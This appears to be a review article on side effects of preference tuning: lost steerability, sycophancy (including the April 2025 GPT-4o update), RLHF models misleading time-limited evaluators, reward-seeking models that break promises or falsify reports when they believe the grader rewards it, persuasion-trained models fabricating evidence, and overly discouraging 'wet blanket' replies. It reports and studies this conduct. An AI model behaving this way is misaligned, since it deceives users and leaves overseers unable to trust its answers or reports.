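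The recovery took only a small number of updates, which suggests that the one-sided training had hidden the ability to take the other side without destroying it. The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the problem, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and practice with one may transfer to the other. The repair also had side effects. In one of the 12 runs, the trained default fell to 35 percent, and in another, only 21 percent of the written answers were usable.

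### How far the result carries over to commercial models

The one-sided training does not reproduce a commercial pipeline, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it does. They trained each model on 219 to 254 questions about a single dimension, repeated three times in both answer orders, and in most runs the same side was always the right answer. Commercial developers train on a very wide range of requests, many of which ask for different styles and roles. Dierking and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Their results show that SFT, DPO and RLHF can all reduce steerability if the training signal is one-sided enough, but they don't show how much training has reduced it in ChatGPT or Claude.

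The experiment even suggests that commercial training can leave steerability intact. At the start of the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished commercial assistant and was highly steerable towards both sides of these questions.

Other research does find a loss of steerability in released models. Dierking and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sorensen, Newman and others, which found this in instruction-tuned models compared with their base versions across a broad range of tasks. They also cite work by Goyal and colleagues, which found that when a prompt contradicted a fact the model had memorised, models relied on the prompt more at first during instruction tuning and then less. Neither finding isolates the effect of preference tuning.

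### Setting the mix of views in advance

A weaker push towards high rewards would preserve more views but also lose some of the benefits of tuning. Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer specify how often each view should appear, and adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model) − λ × (KL divergence of the model's mix of views from the target mix)

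They prove that the added penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among responses that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as they would be under ordinary RLHF. The share of each view in the optimal model is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

In the earlier example, ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1 turns an 80 percent majority into odds of about a million to one. With an even target for the two views and λ at 1, a is 0.91, and the majority view appears 78 percent of the time. If β then shrinks towards zero, the share rises only to 80 percent, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would approach 100 percent. The minority view can still become rare if λ is small or the difference in reward is large.

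The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses language models as judges. One decides whether a prompt raises the disagreement in question, and another places each response on a seven-point scale between the two sides. The training program keeps a running count of the responses at each position and gives extra reward to those that bring the distribution closer to the target.

Dierking and colleagues tuned an SFT version of Llama 3 8B in two separate runs. In one, they rewarded answers that favour competition and status, and set a target for questions about hierarchy that represented both sides equally. The model's default probability for the competitive side rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the KL divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, they rewarded indulgence over restraint and set a balanced target for questions about individual choice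 and group loyalty. The divergence from that target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers, which the target did not include.

These results are preliminary. The same judge scored the answers during training and evaluation, so the models may have learned that judge's habits. The method also matches the mix of views across all relevant prompts combined, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and always the other on the rest. A user with a single question would then still get only one view. The researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

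### When a narrow default is intended

Developers tune models partly to narrow what they say. Matching the public's answers is a poor goal where people are often wrong, as with common misconceptions or mistakes in reasoning. A psychologist simulating participants needs the model to reproduce those errors, but someone who wants help with a calculation does not. Sorensen and colleagues accept that some behaviour needs tight control, and that developers may refuse to let users steer a model towards hate speech.

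Even on matters of taste or values, a model needs some default, because most users don't state their perspective. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. The default does little harm if the assistant then adjusts, but it becomes a defect if the assistant keeps suggesting them or if a researcher uses its answers to estimate what the public eats.

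Users can override a default only if they notice it. A vegan will notice meat in a recipe, but someone who asks for advice about a disagreement with a manager may not realise that the answer reflects a respect for hierarchy, and so has no reason to ask for another view. On questions like these, an answer that sets out the main views helps more people than a default they could override.

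## Answers that win approval without being right

Preference tuning rewards responses that a rater would probably approve of. A model can earn more approval by being right more often, but also by making its mistakes harder to spot or by agreeing with the user. There is good evidence that people often prefer responses that agree with the user. The evidence that tuning makes mistakes harder to spot comes mostly from one experiment, and critics have disputed its design.

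### What the reward stands in for

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the score of a reward model that imitates such verdicts. Training raises the score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that people with limited time can recognise a correct answer. Raters overlook subtle errors and often approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on their choices can learn the same biases and score an answer that only looks better as highly as one that is better.

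This can lead to several outcomes that researchers often treat as one problem.

| Outcome | What the answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing errors | What a rater will fail to notice | The model supports a wrong answer with an invented quotation |
| Sycophancy | What the user believes or wants to hear | The model endorses a mistake only when the user has made it first |
| Reward-seeking | What the model believes its grader rewards | The model breaks a promise because it believes the grader rewards finishing the task |

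Convincing errors, flattery and reward-seeking can each occur without the others. A convincing error can contradict the user, and flattery need not contain a factual error. A reward-seeking model would be blunt with users if it predicted that its grader would reward bluntness. All three also differ from overconfidence in token probabilities and from the ability to change public opinion, which researchers measure in separate trials.

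### Judging answers against the clock

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the dataset's tests for that problem (34 on average). The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then with PPO. They compared the models before and after PPO, so the comparison leaves out the effects of SFT.

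For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming run is therefore closer to RLVR with a weak check than to preference tuning.

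Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had written what, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
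|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three runs, so an accuracy benchmark would have shown almost no change, even though a survey of the evaluators would have shown an improvement. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the number of mistakes can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

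The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the tuned model's evidence was more believable and its arguments were more consistent. The SFT model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes supported both answers at once. The tuned coding model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it was easier to read and its evaluator found the error. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results.

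Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for a correct choice or a program that passed all the tests. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the larger increase came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. For the reading questions, however, the accurate reward did not depend on the model's argument, so the model had no incentive to make it persuasive. Evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure".

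### Missing stories in the question-answering runs

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious problems in the original study's training code. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so there was little to reward except persuasive writing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the tuned models chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

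A follow-up experiment switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. Both models received the full stories, and the language model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during tuning, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the written reasoning but left the text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They say that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, because accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose without a matching gain in correctness, and a rising reward with flat accuracy would still fit that finding.

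Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward model. Their corrected model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether people would accept more of those errors than before tuning.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect.

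In the LessWrong version, Wen's team replies that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Some real raters do work like that. Still, Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either choice, and a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

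The critique and the accurate-reward runs both suggest that the result depends on how much the reward reveals about the truth. Tuning can teach a model to be right if raters can check its answers, but when they can't, it can teach the model to win approval without being right, as the original question-answering runs show. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

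### How preference data reward agreement

Sycophancy has a more direct source in the preference data. In a study first released in 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preferences that Anthropic had collected. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports their main finding that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

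A slight preference for agreement among annotators can have a large effect on the model that is optimal under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before preference tuning the model endorses it 20 percent of the time. If 55 percent of annotators prefer the endorsement to a correction and β is 0.1, the odds of an endorsement grow by a factor of about 7.4, and the optimal model endorses the belief 65 percent of the time. If only 45 percent of annotators prefer the endorsement, the rate falls to 3 percent. If the model endorsed the belief only 1 percent of the time before tuning, a 55 percent majority would raise the rate only to 7 percent.

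This example gives all endorsements the same reward and all corrections the same reward. In practice, rewards vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy increases whenever endorsements are overrepresented among the responses with the highest rewards. With light tuning, only the average rewards matter. With heavy tuning, a few endorsements with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn higher rewards on average.

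To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the corrections did on the rest.

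They then had an SFT model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the selected answers more sycophantic where the reward model favoured endorsements, and less sycophantic where it favoured corrections. A version tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. This comparison separates the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT, but it covers only one pair of checkpoints.

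Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before tuning. In the example with a 55 percent majority, this penalty would be about 0.2, the difference in reward between the two responses. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. That can be hard when a response only hints at agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

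They also suggest that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be worst when people rate responses to their own prompts. They haven't tested this either, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

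OpenAI published two accounts of the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

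Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the new reward. GPT-4o's reinforcement learning also combined many signals, including correctness and safety. The episode is therefore evidence that training that gave more weight to user approval produced sycophancy, but it doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning alone.

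OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the new model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, including those for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

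OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If users like agreement, a sycophantic model will score well on both.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try new models early and to give more weight to its testers' judgments and to long-term satisfaction in user feedback.

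### Sycophancy in 2026 models

By 2026, Anthropic was measuring sycophancy before releasing new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions. An AI investigator played users and set up situations, and an AI judge scored the model's behaviour. The audit defined sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", which includes more than agreeing with factual mistakes. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than Anthropic's earlier models.

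The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on which situations the audit includes. Another Claude model was both the main investigator and the judge, so the audit may miss sycophancy that the judge doesn't recognise. The audit also tested finished models, so it can't show which stage of training reduced sycophancy.

A less sycophantic model isn't necessarily more honest in every way. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a developer instructed it to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

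Reducing sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that counted only excessive agreement would have missed the increase in "wet blanket" responses.

### Siding with the grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. One copy learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write Python code, while its developers prefer ordinary loops. The other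 copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the difference in how often they use comprehensions is the grader gap. If the first copy used them 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points towards the grader's preference.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and the invented documents described RLVR graders. The results are therefore evidence about that kind of reinforcement learning and can't be attributed to preference tuning.

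Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the documents put other authorities in conflict, such as users and developers, the gap stayed near zero throughout the run. Better absorption of the documents therefore does not fully explain the shift toward the grader.

The same pattern appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. These beliefs affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more than the early one's. The second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave the same result. A late checkpoint could therefore pass an honesty test because it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and behave differently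 when it believed otherwise.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flawed rewards had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The team also trained three versions to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured. One of the researchers suggested in *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a LessWrong discussion, that the method could also measure sycophancy, but the team hadn't tried this.

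Anthropic looked for a related sign, reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, most long coding attempts contained such reasoning, and the rate changed little during training. In exercises meant to teach good behaviour, the rate was about 5 percent by the end of training. These figures don't contradict the o3 result, because a model can mention a grader or try to please it without doing both.

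## Effects on how far a model changes people's opinions

Language models can change people's political opinions, and some forms of post-training make them better at it. In the largest trials so far, an undisclosed change to OpenAI's post-training increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness slightly more than researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in scale. No trial has isolated the effect of ordinary preference tuning, so its contribution is unknown.

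### What counts as persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion as attitude change. They ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them read a text or talk to a model, and then ask again. Because people's answers drift a little anyway, researchers also include a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Suppose both groups start with the same average agreement. If the people who talked to the model end at 52 out of 100 and the control group ends at 43, the persuasive effect is 9 percentage points.

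Asking people to rate how persuasive a text is costs less than measuring whether it changes their opinions, but the two measures can disagree. Readers can admire an argument and keep the same opinion, or change their opinion after reading an argument they thought was weak. Preference data resemble these ratings, because nobody checks whether the annotators' opinions changed. Opinion change also differs from the mistakes that Wen and colleagues' evaluators made, which were about whether an answer was correct.

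What the training rewarded also matters. Ordinary preference tuning rewards the responses that raters prefer overall. A developer's undisclosed post-training may include preference tuning along with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and anything else the developer tried. Persuasion tuning directly rewards changing people's opinions. If it works, that shows a model can learn to persuade, but not that it learns this when raters reward helpfulness.

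### Trials with 19 models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 42,357 British adults. Some took part more than once, so the reported total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation. Each person in the treatment groups talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers instructed the model to argue for that position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Conversations averaged nine minutes.

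The average persuasive effect was about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much various changes added to it.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute | +1.59 |
| Giving the model personal details about the user | +0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
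| Reward model choosing each reply, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model choosing each reply, commercial models | +0.63 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

The estimate for scale is most reliable for the open models, because they all received the same SFT on ordinary conversations. Among those models, ten times the compute added 1.83 points, but scale had no reliable effect among models with their developers' own post-training. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

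Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two releases of GPT-4o as equal in scale and attribute the 3.50-point gap between them to post-training. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.19 points. But they describe developers' methods as opaque and can't say which part of the training made the difference, so preference tuning is one of several possible causes. The March release came out a month before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

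The reward model in these experiments is a version of GPT-4o that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection left the persuading model's weights unchanged, so it is not RLHF, but it shows what a reward for opinion change can achieve. The gain was smaller for commercial models, and the researchers suggest that those models' candidates differed too little for the choice to matter much. If so, the loss of variety during post-training limited the gain.

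Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to 9 points, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The gain came from having a version of GPT-4o score every candidate reply, while fine-tuning the open models added almost nothing. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg overstates this result by concluding that people can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

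A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect on their opinions remained. With GPT-4o, a conversation moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. However, the participants were paid survey-takers, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

### More claims and more false ones

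The most persuasive models and prompts produced the most factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers.

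Extra claims can explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have selected replies that were more persuasive for other reasons, such as better-chosen claims.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims accurate. The share was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 GPT-4o than for the August 2024 release. For the March release, 62 percent of claims were accurate when the model was prompted for facts and evidence and 78 percent when it wasn't. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

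The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conditions, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

Even so, more persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical SFT, larger models were more persuasive and more accurate. SFT on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. False claims also seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. After the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, a higher number of false claims was not associated with more persuasion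 in any experiment. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 points.

The size of the fall in accuracy is somewhat uncertain. The automatic ratings agreed well with two professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but the fact-checkers rated only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 GPT-4o. Nobody has validated the ratings for the newer models, whose claims may be harder to check. GPT-4.5's accuracy also differed by 12 to 16 points between two of the experiments. Comparisons within one experiment, such as the one between the two GPT-4o releases, are safer.

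An accuracy benchmark could easily miss a change like this because the evaluator chooses the questions, whereas in a conversation the model selects which claims to make. A model that answers benchmark questions as accurately as before can still make more false claims in conversation if it starts to add details it is less likely to get right. In one experiment, over 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a model released more than two years earlier.

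### A preference stage with no measurable gain

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, come closest to testing a preference-tuning algorithm on its own. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of five sources on ten political questions, such as whether to abolish the penny. All but the neutral texts used the reader's personal details. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after each text.

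| Source of the text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Starting model | 164 | 0.103 |
| Starting model after SFT on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after SFT and IPO | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The persuasive SFT made the model clearly more persuasive than the starting model (d = 0.30). IPO, a variant of DPO that penalises too wide a gap between two responses, added almost nothing (d = 0.03, p = 0.81).

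This is weak evidence that preference tuning has no effect. The standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for the gain from IPO, and the upper end is almost four-fifths of the gain from SFT. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run an equivalence test. They also built the preference pairs from the same dataset they had used for SFT, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. A supplementary analysis puts IPO 0.12 below SFT for people with typical starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with overall averages that differ by less than 0.01.

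The starting model was also unusual, being neither an ordinary base model nor an ordinary assistant. Persuasive SFT might do less for a model that already writes good arguments. In the American trial, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, even though the researchers asked it to be persuasive, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points in the British trials. The American trial may therefore have missed effects that other designs detect. It used fixed texts, had no follow-up and was not preregistered.

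This tuning used a preference algorithm, but it trained the model to persuade. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, and the preferred one was the argument that had changed earlier readers' opinions more, whether or not it was the better response.

The British trials found the opposite pattern, with no significant gain from SFT and a clear gain from the reward model. But the two reward stages were too different for the results to show that one type of training is generally better for persuasion. IPO adjusted a model's weights using a fixed set of old arguments. The British reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations and chose among new replies to what the user had just written, which gave it more chances to find a reply that worked.

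### Rewarding belief change in a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the listener because reinforcement learning needs thousands of judgments and human listeners are slow and expensive. It drew on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported its belief in a conviction, from 0 to 1, after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's only reward was the increase in the juror's belief.

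After 100 training steps, the prosecutor was much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 0.1, the largest possible increase in belief was 0.9. Before training, Qwen3-4B achieved an average increase of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B one of 0.37. After training, both averaged 0.86. The number of claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror to update its belief. Fabrication also increased in two settings the models had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition.

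Wei and colleagues then tried to stop the models from using unacceptable persuasion strategies. Explaining in the prompt which strategies were acceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims brought them to near-perfect accuracy on that task but hardly changed how they argued. Subtracting a penalty for each unacceptable strategy cut the number of such strategies by more than half, but it also limited the improvement in persuasion to 26 or 27 percent over 200 steps. The best compromise combined the penalty with instructions and some supervised fine-tuning on honest arguments.

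### Why a simulated listener may not stand for a person

The juror's reactions may differ from people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue with them and mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. They asked eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

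The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were wrong about 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Some of the disagreement may be because posters didn't read every reply or mark every good one. But the errors also followed a pattern. People responded more to new content and assertive wording, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the words of the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They agreed with one another more than with people, so using several models as listeners would not necessarily solve the problem.

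A model trained against a simulated listener may therefore learn what works on that listener. False information was among the strategies most strongly associated with belief change in the simulated juror, whereas the British trials found no sign that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications. If it failed to detect an invented fact, it could be swayed by it as a juror and leave it out of the count as an auditor. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding belief change alone can teach a model to fabricate, but much weaker evidence of how persuasive the trained model would be with people.

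### What is known about ordinary preference tuning

There is almost no direct evidence that ordinary preference tuning makes a model more persuasive. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it does, because RLHF makes responses sound natural and hides the human choices behind them. They base this on rhetorical theory and didn't measure anyone's attitudes.

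Finished assistants influence people's opinions even without being told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or talked to a model about travel. Average opinions shifted compared with the travel group, but the shifts were small compared with those in studies that tell the model to persuade. They tended to go in the same direction as shifts in deliberative polls, where citizens hear from experts and discuss the issues with each other, so this kind of influence isn't necessarily harmful.

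Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models, despite their different post-training. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the trial could easily have missed moderate differences. It also included no base or SFT versions, so it can't show what preference tuning added.

Preference tuning could make models more persuasive because reward models tend to favour confident responses. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why (2025)* reports that models expressed more conviction and hedged less than people who were paid to persuade, and it cites earlier research in which confident speakers seemed more credible. The models' persuasive advantage shrank as the experiment went on, perhaps because participants got used to their style. Tuned assistants also tend to write longer answers, which leaves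 room for more claims.

Other effects of tuning could reduce persuasion. A model that presents both sides of a contentious question, as Llama 2's chat version usually did, may push the user less in either direction. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, so it will not change their mind, though it may strengthen a view they already hold. Theory alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

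### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could start with a public SFT checkpoint, such as one from Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, and train two versions of it. One would be preference-tuned on ordinary helpfulness judgments, with no persuasive writing in the data. The other would get the same amount of additional SFT on the preferred responses alone. If only the preference-tuned version became more persuasive, the likely cause would be the comparison between responses rather than the text of the preferred ones.

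The researchers would then randomly assign people to talk to the original checkpoint, one of the two new versions, or a model that discusses only travel. In half of the political conversations, the model would be told to argue for a randomly chosen side, which would measure its ability to persuade. In the other half, it would discuss the issue as an assistant normally does. Because these conversations have no assigned side, coders who haven't seen the participants' answers would judge which side each conversation favoured. Participants would state their opinions before the conversation, straight after it and a month later.

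The main result would be the direct difference in opinion change between the preference-tuned version and the SFT versions. It may be only a point or two, since even the two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, so the trial would need many more people than the 835 in the American study. The team should decide in advance how small a difference would count as no effect, so that they could interpret a null result. Another group could talk to a preference-tuned model limited to the same number of claims as the SFT model. If the difference disappeared, the additional claims would probably explain it.

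The researchers should have fact-checkers rate each claim's accuracy without knowing which version wrote it, and should run the usual benchmarks on every version. They would also need to repeat the training in several model families, because a single pair of checkpoints could differ by chance.

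## How to test for these changes

Developers could detect most of these side effects with data they already have or can collect cheaply. They can use stored answer probabilities to check for overconfidence and repeated samples to check for a loss of variety. Measuring persuasion or how often people miss errors requires trials with people, and detecting small effects can take thousands of participants.

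### Rescoring old benchmark results

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration measures need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Most benchmarks already supply both. An evaluator who saved the probabilities of the answer letters A to D can measure calibration on old results without running the model again.

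Two scores suit this purpose:

Brier score = (confidence − outcome)²

log score = −ln(probability given to the outcome)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the log score, the probability given to the outcome is the confidence if the answer is right, and 1 minus the confidence if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

| Answer | Accuracy mark | Brier score | Log score |
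|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 55% confident | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, 99% confident | 0 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| Right, 55% confident | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
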